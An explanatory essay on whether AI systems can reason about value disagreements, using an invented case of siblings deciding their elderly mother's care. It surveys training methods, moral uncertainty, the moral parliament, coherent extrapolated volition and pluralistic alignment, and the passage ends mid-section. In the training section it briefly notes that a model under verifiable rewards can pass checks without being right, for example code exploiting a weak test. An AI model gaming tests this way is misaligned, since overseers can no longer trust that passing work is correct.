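# Objective and subjective reasoning: can AI systems handle value disagreements that facts cannot settle?

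## Disagreement that remains when the facts are agreed

A value disagreement is a disagreement about what is good, right, fair or fitting that would remain if the parties agreed on all the other facts. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether reasoning can settle such disagreements. AI developers now face a version of this problem, because anyone can put a value disagreement to a chatbot, and its developers have to decide what a good reply would be. AI systems have improved fastest on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, so researchers dispute whether and how these systems should reason about values.

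The following example is invented and will be used throughout. Ana and Ben have a mother aged 84. Both accept that her risk of a serious fall is 30% a year if she stays at home and 10% a year in a care home, and both have heard her ask to stay. Ana would still move her, because she thinks reducing the risk of a fall that could kill or disable their mother matters more than her request. Ben would let her stay because he thinks where she lives is for her to decide.

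### Kinds of disagreement

The philosopher Pamela Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, separates three kinds of disagreement that an AI system might have to handle. In a descriptive disagreement, people differ about an ordinary fact, as when Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. In a preference disagreement, they want different things without disagreeing about any fact, as when Carla wants to spend a shared holiday skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. In a moral disagreement, they differ about what is right or valuable, as when Emma thinks that she and Fred have an obligation to give their holiday money to charity and Fred thinks they do not. Robinson adds that Emma and Fred may be equally keen on the holiday, and each may want to go only if going is morally permissible, so their disagreement is not one of preference.

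These kinds of disagreement call for different treatment. With Alice and Bob, the aim is to find out whether the cinema is open. A system that cannot look up the opening hours can use their opinions as evidence and perhaps put the chance that it is open at one half. A system that knows the cinema is closed should give Alice's mistaken belief no weight. Carla and Dan have no fact to find out, so the sensible aim is an arrangement both can accept. Robinson argues that it is not obvious which treatment fits Emma and Fred.

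If Ana had put the risk at home at 30% and Ben had put it at 12%, a specialist in falls might have helped. They could have bargained if Ana had wanted her mother close by for easy visits and Ben had wanted to keep the family house. But they actually disagree about how much a person's own wish should count against her safety. Robinson would call that a moral disagreement, a term she uses only where there is some fact for the parties to be right or wrong about. "Value disagreement" is a more cautious term because it leaves open whether Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

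Sixty years earlier, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, drew a different distinction, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to leave the other's belief alone. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so that both cannot be satisfied, and neither will let the matter rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes an example of his, close to that of Ana and Ben, in which a mother does not want her son John to play football because it is dangerous, and John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

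A disagreement about somebody's attitudes is still a disagreement in belief. In Stevenson's example, two men differ over whether most voters will favour a tax. In the family example, Ana might suspect that their mother asks to stay only to spare her children the cost of the care home, while Ben believes she asks because she loves the house. Their question has a factual answer, and they can ask their mother for it.

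Most real disputes, unlike the invented one, also involve disagreement about facts. Stevenson gives the example of a union that says workers ought to get more pay and a company that says they ought not. The two sides have opposed attitudes to the raise, but they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company can afford. He thinks the attitudes still predominate, because they determine which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's view of the present wage. Once the company comes to favor the higher wage, the union stops pressing its figures on the cost of living, even if the company still rejects them.

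A real Ana and Ben would probably be arguing about several things at once, including how much a stair rail and an alarm would reduce the risk at home, and whether their mother would settle in the care home or be miserable there. Ben may also have overlooked how a yearly risk adds up. If the risks stay constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one serious fall within three years is about 66% at home (1 − 0.7³) and 27% in the care home (1 − 0.9³). Someone who had calmly accepted the yearly figure might not accept the three-year one. A good part of a heated quarrel can be about facts without either party noticing.

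It therefore makes sense to look for the factual part of a disagreement first. Stevenson thought it useful for people to assume that if they come to share their beliefs, they will come to share their attitudes, because this leads them to look for where their beliefs differ. But he saw no good evidence that the assumption is generally true. Two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of logic, overlook no relevant evidence and still disagree, because they differ in temperament, early training or social status. He declined to say whether this happens often. A disagreement like Ana and Ben's is therefore clearly possible, but how many family quarrels are like theirs is an empirical question.

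In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then pass, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), takes him to mean that no argument that is valid by logic alone leads from premises without moral words to a conclusion with them, since a valid argument cannot yield what its premises do not contain. Ana reasons that their mother ought to move because her risk of a serious fall is 30% at home and 10% in the care home. The conclusion does not follow until Ana adds a premise such as "a reduction of 20 percentage points in the risk of a serious fall outweighs a person's wish about where to live", which Ben rejects. Ben's argument that their mother ought to stay because she asks to stay also lacks a moral premise.

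The logician Arthur Prior found exceptions to the rule, such as the inference from "she is 84" to "either she is 84 or she ought to move". That inference is valid, but it would remain valid if "ought to move" were replaced with any other predicate, so Pigden restricts the rule to conclusions in which the moral word cannot be replaced so freely. He also warns against drawing too much from the rule. Hume thought that there are moral truths, and that facts about what people approve of when they are informed and unbiased make them true, although some philosophers have used his remark to argue that moral judgements merely express feelings and are neither true nor false. The rule shows that Ana and Ben cannot deduce what to do from non-moral facts alone, however many they agree on, but it leaves open whether their dispute has a right answer.

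### What counts as correct in training

How an AI system responds to such a dispute depends partly on the ground truth in its training, meaning the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the ground truth changes from one stage of training to the next.

Training begins by adjusting the model to give a higher probability to whatever word, or piece of a word, comes next in passages from a very large body of writing. The correct continuation is simply what the writer wrote. If a daughter is explaining why she moved her mother into care, the correct continuation is her reasons, and the same holds for a son explaining why he refused. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Nathan Lambert (2025) gives a model at this point an unfinished sentence about who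 was president of the United States in 2006. The model produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of requests with suitable replies, gets it to answer the question and stop.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Raters compare replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score, and they adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. As Lambert points out, the preferred reply is often better than the alternatives but not correct in any absolute sense, and all the replies may be wrong. The process also discards detail. Some early projects let raters record the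 strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a binary choice before training the reward model.

Suppose that 60 raters out of 100 prefer a reply that advises moving the mother and 40 prefer one that advises letting her stay. A common formula for reward models, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

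where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. To reproduce the 60–40 split, the first reply's score has to exceed the second's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. So the reward model treats moving her as the somewhat better advice. Nothing in the two scores tells a developer whether the 40 misread the figures, cared more about independence or had a different sort of mother in mind. Lambert makes a related point about the data in general: inconsistent ratings may conceal differences between people's situations, which a reward model can average over "without resolving".

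The newest of the main methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the method under this name, kept the objective of RLHF and replaced the reward model with a checking function. In both methods, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from a reference model),

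where the second term discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, and the number β sets how strongly. In RLHF the reward is the learned score. In RLVR it is often simply 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the places where such checks exist: mathematics, code that can run against tests, formal proofs, factual questions with an entry in a database, and games that somebody wins. With no learned reward model in the loop, the language model cannot exploit that model's errors. It can still find answers that pass without being right, for instance code that takes advantage of a weak test.

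Ana and Ben's dispute has no check of this kind. A program can confirm that the care home lowers the yearly risk by 20 percentage points, but it cannot return a 1 for "move her" or "let her stay" unless somebody has already decided which is correct, and that is what they are arguing about. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the two methods as complements, with RLVR for tasks that allow external checking and RLHF for tasks that are "subjective or context-dependent".

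The Tulu 3 models finished their training on checkable problems, but not every model does. They were trained first on about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through RLVR on a much larger scale, but its last stage mixed checkable problems with preference rewards. According to Lambert, leading commercial models now go through many rounds of training, and their makers have not published the full details.

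Developers have also begun to use reinforcement learning where no checkable answer exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rewards based on rubrics, which are written criteria for grading a reply. A rubric could give a reply to Ana and Ben credit for stating the risks accurately and for taking their mother's request seriously. Rubrics let developers train models on a wider range of tasks, but whoever writes the rubric still chooses the standard. A line such as "recommends the safer option" would decide the matter in Ana's favour before the model replied.

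Sorting tasks into checkable and uncheckable affects what developers try to build. The blogger andreiski observes in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* that people who class a task as "objective" train on ground truth and measure progress with benchmarks, while people who class it as "subjective" model the range of opinion or adapt the output to the user. The blogger objects to the label "subjective" because it suggests that any answer is as good as another. People give reasons for their positions on such questions, and some reasons are better than others. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on checkable problems makes a model any better at judging those reasons.

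### Ways of responding

Robinson imagines an "AI Decider", a system that people could hand any decision to, and asks how it should decide when the people it affects disagree morally. She sorts the proposals in the literature into three groups. Moral solutions apply a moral theory or a set of principles and largely ignore who thinks what. Compromise solutions feed the parties' views into a method, such as a vote, for reaching a fair or acceptable outcome. Epistemic solutions treat the parties' views as evidence about the moral truth.

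Compromise is the most popular of these among AI researchers. Robinson suspects this is partly because they tend to treat moral disagreement as a kind of preference disagreement. She does not think the existence of moral facts would rule out compromise, since there could be good moral reasons to compromise even if Ana, say, were right. She proposes choosing, case by case, the method with the least moral risk, by which she means the chance of getting things morally wrong together with what would be lost. No single method is best in every case by this standard. Designers also cannot avoid contentious choices, because people dispute even whether to start from a vote or from a theory.

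Unlike an AI Decider, which has to decide, a chatbot that Ana consults can lay out the considerations and leave the decision to the family. The range of positions is therefore wider than Robinson's three families, and five views cover most of it. One is that an AI system should reason towards better answers by weighing Ana's arguments against Ben's and saying which are stronger. Another is that it should represent the spread of human judgement, showing Ana and Ben how many people would side with each of them and who those people are. Some researchers look for a fair procedure that Ana and Ben could both accept before knowing what it would recommend. Others would have the system present each side as well as its own supporters would, without giving a verdict. Some critics doubt that AI systems understand value disputes well enough to be trusted with any of these tasks.

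## Reasoning towards better answers

People who want an AI system to weigh Ana's arguments against Ben's accept that no program can check the conclusion. They think people can still reason about such a question well or badly, and that an AI system could help them reason well.

### Judging arguments

The blogger andreiski defends this view by separating arguments from positions. It is hard to rank the claims "we have free will" and "we do not" on their own, but it is possible to rank the reasons people give for them. One argument for free will is that when I raise my hand, I undeniably experience myself as the author of the movement, so free will exists. Another is that even if physical causes determine every event, someone who acts on their own reasons without compulsion is free in the sense people care about. The blogger expects most readers to prefer the second argument. It answers a specific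 worry, while the first doesn't explain how a feeling of authorship could show that free will exists.

Ben could likewise argue that his mother should stay because old people belong in their own homes. Or he could argue that she understands the risk, would bear most of the harm from a fall herself, and has decided that living in her house is worth it. Ana can see that the second argument is better without agreeing with its conclusion. But both arguments are for staying, just as both of the blogger's are for free will. Ana still needs to make the harder comparison between the best case for moving and the best case for staying.

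A reply that avoids the comparison is not much use to her. The blogger imagines a client asking a therapist whether to leave a partner. The therapist thinks for a long time, then answers that the client could leave or stay. The client has to act, and so needs reasons for and against each option. The blogger objects to systems that only list the options, not to the aim of serving people with different values.

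Argument can also change the standards people judge by. Feminist critics showed how the literary canon, the works a culture treats as essential reading, had left out women writers, and postcolonial critics showed how Western canons had helped to justify colonial power. According to andreiski, the canon changed both because tastes shifted and because these critics won arguments about what literature is for. A sceptic could say that winning an argument in a university is different from being right, but the example still shows that people can revise a standard by giving reasons.

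If arguments about values can be better or worse, we might expect philosophers to have settled more of them by now. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of some 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, about 47% of whom replied. Respondents were divided over the main theories of right action: 26% favoured deontology (some acts are wrong even when they have the best results), 24% consequentialism (only results matter) and 18% virtue ethics (good character comes first). The other 32% chose none of these.

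Chalmers explains such results by what he calls premise deniability. Mathematicians start from axioms, and physicists from observations, that nearly everyone in their field accepts. A philosopher who argues for a strong conclusion almost always needs at least one premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much. Ana's argument needs the premise that a family should protect a parent from serious harm when it can. Ben can deny that this holds when the parent understands and accepts the risk. But he must then either let his mother stay even if her risk rises to 80% a year, or say at what point the risk becomes too high and why.

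The usual outcome is what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement". Each side learns what else it has to accept and replaces cruder versions of its view with refined ones. The dispute can go on for centuries without being arbitrary, because people can examine the premise they disagree about. Chalmers adds that a deniable premise may still be true and known to be true, and that an argument that fails to move a committed opponent may persuade someone undecided. But he thinks few arguments for positive answers to the big questions would persuade every competent undecided philosopher. He also finds about as much disagreement among the ablest philosophers as among the rest, so greater skill at arguing has not by itself produced agreement among humans.

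### Reflective equilibrium

The philosophers in that survey agreed more about one case than about any of the theories. Asked whether to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, 68% said yes and 8% said no. Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), uses principles and judgements about cases to correct each other.

The method starts from considered judgements, which a person makes calmly, knowing the relevant facts and with nothing to gain. Suppose Ana is confident that her mother should move, and that a neighbour should be allowed to refuse an operation even though it would cut his risk of dying this year by 20 percentage points. She then looks for a principle that explains both judgements. "Reducing the risk of serious harm by 20 percentage points outweighs a person's wish" explains why her mother should move, but it also implies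 that doctors may operate on the neighbour against his will.

To resolve the conflict, Ana could decide that the neighbour should have the operation after all, or that her mother may stay. She could also amend the principle, for example to let a family override a wish only when following it would put a heavy burden on other people. Ana lives nearby, so her mother's falls would put such a burden on her. She then tries the amended principle on new cases, such as whether parents may forbid an adult son to ride a motorcycle because they would have to nurse him after a crash. If the principle allows this and she finds that unacceptable, she revises again, and she stops when her principles and her judgements fit together. In the fuller version of the method, which Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

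A chatbot could help with every step of this. It could suggest principles, search for cases where they give unwelcome results, and remind Ana of something she said earlier that no longer fits. Nobody would have to program a moral theory into it first. Ana would make each revision herself, so the result would be her own considered view.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considered what goal the makers of a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world should give it. He proposed that the AI should predict where reflection would lead. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

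The machine would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In Ana's case, knowing more would correct any mistake she has made about the care home. Thinking faster would give her the equivalent of weeks of reflection, in which she might find a plan nobody has suggested. Being more the person she wishes she were would remove any motive for the move that she thinks should not count, perhaps that she is tired of driving over. Yudkowsky also wants the prediction to include how people would influence one another as they developed, since nobody forms their values alone.

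The machine would then look for agreement among the extrapolated wishes of all humanity. Yudkowsky would count the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He measures how reliable an extrapolation is in three ways: "spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The greater these are, the less readily the machine should act. It should also require more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. Where the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

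No existing system can make such predictions about a single person, let alone everyone. Yudkowsky's advice about ordinary life is easier to apply. He says people are bad at extrapolating and prone to interfere in each other's lives "for their own good", so a friend should extrapolate someone's wishes only as far as that person would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Ana and Ben's mother has heard the figures and still asks to stay, so by this standard her children cannot claim that deep down she wants to go. Ana could accept that and still think that safety matters more than her mother's wishes.

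### Acting under moral uncertainty

The family may have to choose while Ana is still unsure which of these considerations matters more. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, ask how someone in her position ought to act. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true, as distinct from uncertainty about other facts. They measure a person's confidence in each theory with a credence between 0 and 1, and the strength of the reasons a theory gives for an option with a score they call choiceworthiness. They then recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is

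(credence in theory 1 × the option's score on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × its score on theory 2) + …

Suppose Ana's credence is 0.6 that safety comes first and 0.4 that her mother's wishes do. The scores below are invented.

| | Safety first (0.6) | Wishes first (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | +10 | −40 | 6 − 16 = −10 |
| Stay | −10 | +10 | −6 + 4 = −2 |

Staying is the better choice, even though Ana thinks the safety view is more likely to be true. If the wishes view is true, moving her mother is a grave wrong, and a 40% chance of a grave wrong outweighs a 60% chance of a lesser one. With these scores, moving becomes the better choice only if Ana's credence in the safety view exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

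Following the likelier theory would be simpler, but the result then depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Ana divides her safety view into two versions, one concerned only with deaths and the other also with disability, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The wishes view, at 0.4, is now the likeliest single theory, so under the rule she should stay rather than move, although both versions of the safety view favour moving. Defenders of the rule have replied that two theories should count as one if a person is certain that they will never recommend different acts. MacAskill and colleagues answer that hardly any theories would pass that test. In their example, Tracy gives a credence of 2% to one theory and 1% to each of 98 slightly different versions of a rival. Under the amended rule she should follow the 2% theory, even when all 98 versions of the rival oppose the act it recommends.

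Tracy could instead choose the option most likely to be right. That avoids the counting problem but doesn't account for how much is at stake. People do weigh the stakes under ordinary uncertainty. For example, someone deciding whether to insure a house considers how bad a fire would be as well as how likely it is. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to use a different rule for moral uncertainty.

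Kyle Bogosian applied this approach to machines in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017), arguing that because people disagree so much about morality, designers should build machines that are uncertain about it. Someone would still have to supply the credences, and MacAskill and colleagues mostly leave aside what credences people ought to have. Ana and Ben would supply different ones, and the difference could change the decision. With a credence of 0.9 in the safety view, moving wins by 5 to −8, but with 0.2, staying wins by 6 to −30. A system that followed what Robinson calls an epistemic solution could treat their opposed opinions as evidence and choose a credence in between, but Ana and Ben could reasonably ask why it gave their opinions the weights it did.

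### The problem of comparing scales

A deeper difficulty is that rescaling one view's scores can change the result without changing the view. Dividing every score on the wishes view by four gives moving −10 and staying +2.5. The expected value of moving is then 6 − 4 = 2 and that of staying is −6 + 1 = −5, so moving now comes out ahead. The wishes view still favours staying, and it would remain unchanged however many options Ana added, because dividing all its scores by four preserves their order and the ratios of the gaps between them.

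In what MacAskill and colleagues call an interval-scale theory, the scores contain only the order of the options and these ratios. As on a temperature scale, the size of a unit and the position of zero are conventions. If a set of scores CW represents the theory, so does k × CW + c for any positive k and any c. Changing c doesn't affect how the options compare, since it raises or lowers them all equally. Changing k alters how much the theory counts relative to the others. In the example, staying wins if k is above 0.6 and moving wins if it is below. To get an answer, Ana has to know how serious a wrong on one view is compared with a wrong on the other, and she cannot learn this from either view alone.

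MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons are often meaningful, and that where they are not, there is still a principled way to put theories on a common scale. They propose adjusting the scores so that each theory has the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes the aim as giving theories "equal say" and points out that the method can break accepted rules of rational choice or else be very hard to apply.

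The family's case shows both problems. If Ana equalises the variance over just the two options, each view gives +1 to the option it favours and −1 to the other. Moving then scores 0.2 and staying scores −0.2. With only two options, this method always favours the likelier view, regardless of how much is at stake on each view. The weights also depend on which options are listed, so adding a third can reverse the order of the first two. She could avoid this by equalising the variance over every choice she might conceivably face, but then someone would have to score them all.

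### The moral parliament

Another repair doesn't need a common scale. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Ana's parliament would have 60 delegates for safety and 40 for her mother's wishes. If they decided by simple majority, the safety delegates would win every vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer "proportional chances voting", in which an option that gets 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of being chosen. The delegates can also propose new options and make deals before they vote.

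Suppose one delegate proposes that the mother stay at home with a daily carer and an alarm, which scores +4 on the safety view and +5 on the wishes view. Without a deal, each side votes for its favourite option and faces a lottery with a 60% chance that she moves. On their own scales, the lottery's expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 for the safety delegates and 0.6 × (−40) + 0.4 × 10 = −20 for the wishes delegates. Both sides do better with the carer, so they vote for it. Dividing the wishes scores by four makes no difference, because the lottery's −5 is still worse than the carer's 1.25, and neither side has to compare its scores with the other's.

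The carer is not the best option on either view. MacAskill and colleagues defend such choices with the case of Susan, who is choosing between three treatments and is half sure that the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of the treatments are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third, even though she is certain that it is slightly wrong. The carer would also have the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 4.4 on the original scores and 2.9 after the division.

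The parliament also limits the influence of extreme theories. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness might let this theory govern most of what they do, even while thinking it almost certainly false, because so much would be at stake if it were true. In the parliament, a theory with a credence of 1% gets 1% of the delegates. *What is moral uncertainty?*, a page in an AI safety textbook, recommends the approach for AI systems partly for this reason, and adds that it could adapt as values change and make a system's reasoning easier to inspect.

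The parliament works less well when there is no compromise to find. If the family cannot afford a carer, the delegates have little to trade within this decision, and proportional chances voting gives a 60% chance that the mother moves. Neither Ana nor Ben is likely to think a lottery is the right way to decide. The outcome also depends heavily on the parliament's rules, and there is no consensus on what they should be. Bostrom called the idea "a kind of metaphor" and thought it somewhat underspecified. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) has since developed it using bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties reach agreements.

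### Divergent endpoints and biased starting points

Reflection may not lead to a single result. Ana's final view might depend on whether she read first about injuries from falls or about loneliness in care homes. New knowledge can also change what a person cares about. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. If education gave the hunter the scientist's interests, it would be hard to say whether it had revealed what he wanted all along or changed what he wanted.

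Yudkowsky accepts that different starting designs could lead to different stable endpoints. He replies that this would be tolerable if each endpoint were good, and that the machine should in any case act only where people's wishes agree. That restriction makes the method safer, but may also make it useless for the deepest disputes. If Ana and Ben would still disagree about their mother after unlimited reflection, extrapolation cannot settle the question. Reflective equilibrium has the same limit, since they could each reach a consistent view that conflicts with the other's. It is disputed whether well-informed people would eventually converge, and whether there are moral facts for them to converge on.

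The starting judgements may also be biased. Someone who begins with a prejudice against old people and makes all their other opinions fit it will end up with a consistent prejudice. Rawls's restriction to calm and disinterested judgements helps with bias that comes from panic or self-interest. It helps less with bias from upbringing, which people can hold calmly, and it may exclude too much if fear or grief sometimes alerts people to what matters. Yudkowsky answers a broader objection, that human beings are too rotten for their extrapolated wishes to be any good. He replies that any standard the critic judges them by also came from a human mind, so the material for correcting bad judgements must be somewhere in people already.

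This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to start from somewhere other than human judgement, but it does not show that reflection will find every error. Yudkowsky himself points out that slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and people today may share mistakes that none of them can notice. An AI system could help by raising cases that a person would never have thought of, but its choice of cases can also introduce bias. If a chatbot asked Ana only about old people who were injured at home, she could reflect carefully on every case and become more certain that her mother should move.

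## Representing the spread of human judgement

Ana could also ask what other people would do in her place. Some researchers want an AI system to answer that question from a record of many people's judgements instead of weighing the arguments itself. If a chatbot always advised moving, Ana wouldn't learn from it how many people side with Ben. Other people may also know something that she and Ben don't. A nurse may have watched dozens of patients settle into care homes, and a widower could explain why he refused to leave his house.

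The usual way of collecting judgements makes their spread difficult to represent. Developers ask several annotators (people who label or rate examples used to train or test a model) to judge each example, then keep only the most common answer. In effect, they treat everyone who answered differently as mistaken.

### Disagreement as information

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) arrange labelling tasks on a scale. At one end, annotators count how often the name Susan occurs in a document, and if their totals differ, someone has probably miscounted. At the other end, they decide whether a remark is sexist, which requires drawing on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll argue that tasks of the second kind have no single correct label, so the differences between annotators are part of what the developer should measure.

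Insisting on agreement can spoil a task of this second kind. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and focused on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against the assumption of a single truth. They traced disagreement to the task, the input and the annotator, as Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026). All three could contribute to disagreement in the family's case. Annotators might read "Should she move?" as "what is safest?" or "what is right?". The description might not mention whether the mother has dementia. And annotators who understand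 the question and know all the facts might still weigh safety and wishes differently.

Valerio Basile and colleagues argued in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) that developers should consider disagreement when they test models too. Barbara Plank (2022) preferred the term "human label variation", because "disagreement" can suggest that somebody is wrong. By 2024 the question had widened from how to label a sentence to how a chatbot should reply. That year Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out a framework for pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ, instead of designing them around one average set of values.

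The chatbot's reply should depend on why annotators disagree. Khurana and colleagues call an input ambiguous if it lacks information that people need to interpret it, and polyphonic if it allows several valid perspectives. If annotators disagree because nobody told them whether the mother has dementia, the chatbot should ask Ana whether she does. If they disagree about how much a wish should count, asking more about the mother won't settle it, so the chatbot should tell Ana that people differ. Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers and concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to this distinction.

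### How much detail to keep

Suppose a developer puts the family's case to 100 people, and 60 say the mother should stay while 40 say she should move. The simplest record is the majority label, "stay", which a vote of 99 to 1 would also have produced.

A soft label is a training target that records the share of annotators who gave each answer, here 0.60 for "stay" and 0.40 for "move". Developers then train the model to bring its predicted probabilities close to these shares. If the model gives "stay" a probability of q, a common measure of its error, the cross-entropy loss, is

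−(0.60 × ln q + 0.40 × ln(1 − q)).

With the majority label alone, the loss is −ln q. Training lowers whichever loss the developer has chosen.

| Predicted probability of "stay" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.05 |

The soft-label loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 0.60, and it is much higher at 0.95 because 40 people disagreed. The majority-label loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1, so it pushes the model towards near-certainty on a question that divides people 60 to 40.

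A language model can also learn to state in its reply how divided people are. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a model to give a label, a short rationale and a confidence score between 0.5 and 1. Part of its reward is 1 minus the gap between its confidence and the share of annotators who chose that label. If 60% of annotators chose "stay", giving that label with a confidence of 0.95 would earn 0.65 on this part, and a confidence of 0.60 would earn the full 1. They tested the method on sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language, and report that it reduced overconfidence on borderline examples without making the labels less accurate. One drawback is that people usually take a confidence of 0.60 to mean that the model may be wrong, when here it means that people are divided, which the model could be quite sure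 of.

A soft label does not show who gave which answer. To keep that information, developers can model each annotator separately, for instance by giving each one a learned list of numbers that represents how that person tends to judge. The model might learn that someone who would move the mother also tends to favour safety in questions about motorcycles and risky operations. But Parappan and Henao (2026) point out in *Labels have Human Values* that such models struggle to predict the judgements of people who were not in the training data, such as Ana, who was not one of the 100 annotators.

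Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds on models of individual annotators. The developer specifies a jury, perhaps six people over 75, four adults with elderly parents and two nurses. The system picks annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would answer and combines the predictions into a verdict. The developer has to state whose judgement counts, whereas a majority label depends on who happened to be in the sample. The developer can also change the jury after training and see whether the verdict changes.

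A value profile is a written description of the values that could have led a person to make certain judgements. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, infers a profile from a set of one person's judgements. A profile might read "puts physical safety first, but respects refusals from people who understand the risk". A model then uses the profile to predict the person's other judgements.

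Sorensen compared giving the model a profile with giving it the person's original judgements, which he calls rater demonstrations. The profiles preserved more than 70% of the predictive information in the demonstrations. Roughly, if seeing someone's past answers reduced the prediction error by 10 points, reading the profile would reduce it by more than 7. That is a lot for a short text, and people can read and correct it. But a profile is still a guess at someone's values. Two people might give the same answers for different reasons, so a profile that predicts both of them well could be wrong about the values of one.

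### Three forms of pluralism

These methods store human judgements, but developers still have to decide what a chatbot should do with them. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three answers in 2024. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the same three to organise its survey of 70 works.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time. A chatbot of this kind would tell Ana that some people would move her mother because a bad fall could end her independence, others would respect her mother's request because she understands the risk, and others would try a daily carer first. It would not say how many people hold each view.

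Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. Ana could ask the chatbot to reason about the matter as someone who puts independence first would, which could help her understand Ben. But if she asked it to reason from her own values, it might only repeat her opinion.

Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as some group of people. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

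P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group. P_M is the probability that the model gives the answer, and P_H is the share of people in the group who give it. For Ana's question, the model should give "stay" a probability of 0.60. It could tell her about the 60–40 split. If it simply drew an answer at random in those proportions, it would match the group perfectly over many conversations, but Ana would hear "stay" or "move" and not learn that people disagree.

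Success at one form does not imply success at another. A chatbot could describe both sides well but be badly wrong about how many people take each. It could also give the national figures correctly but rely on a stereotype when asked to reason as a nurse would. A later section covers how accurately current models reproduce human opinion.

### Training a model to cover several views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train models to offer several perspectives without being asked. They start from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations, each with perspectives written by a language model and reviewed by people. They remove near-duplicates and make sure every situation has at least five distinct perspectives.

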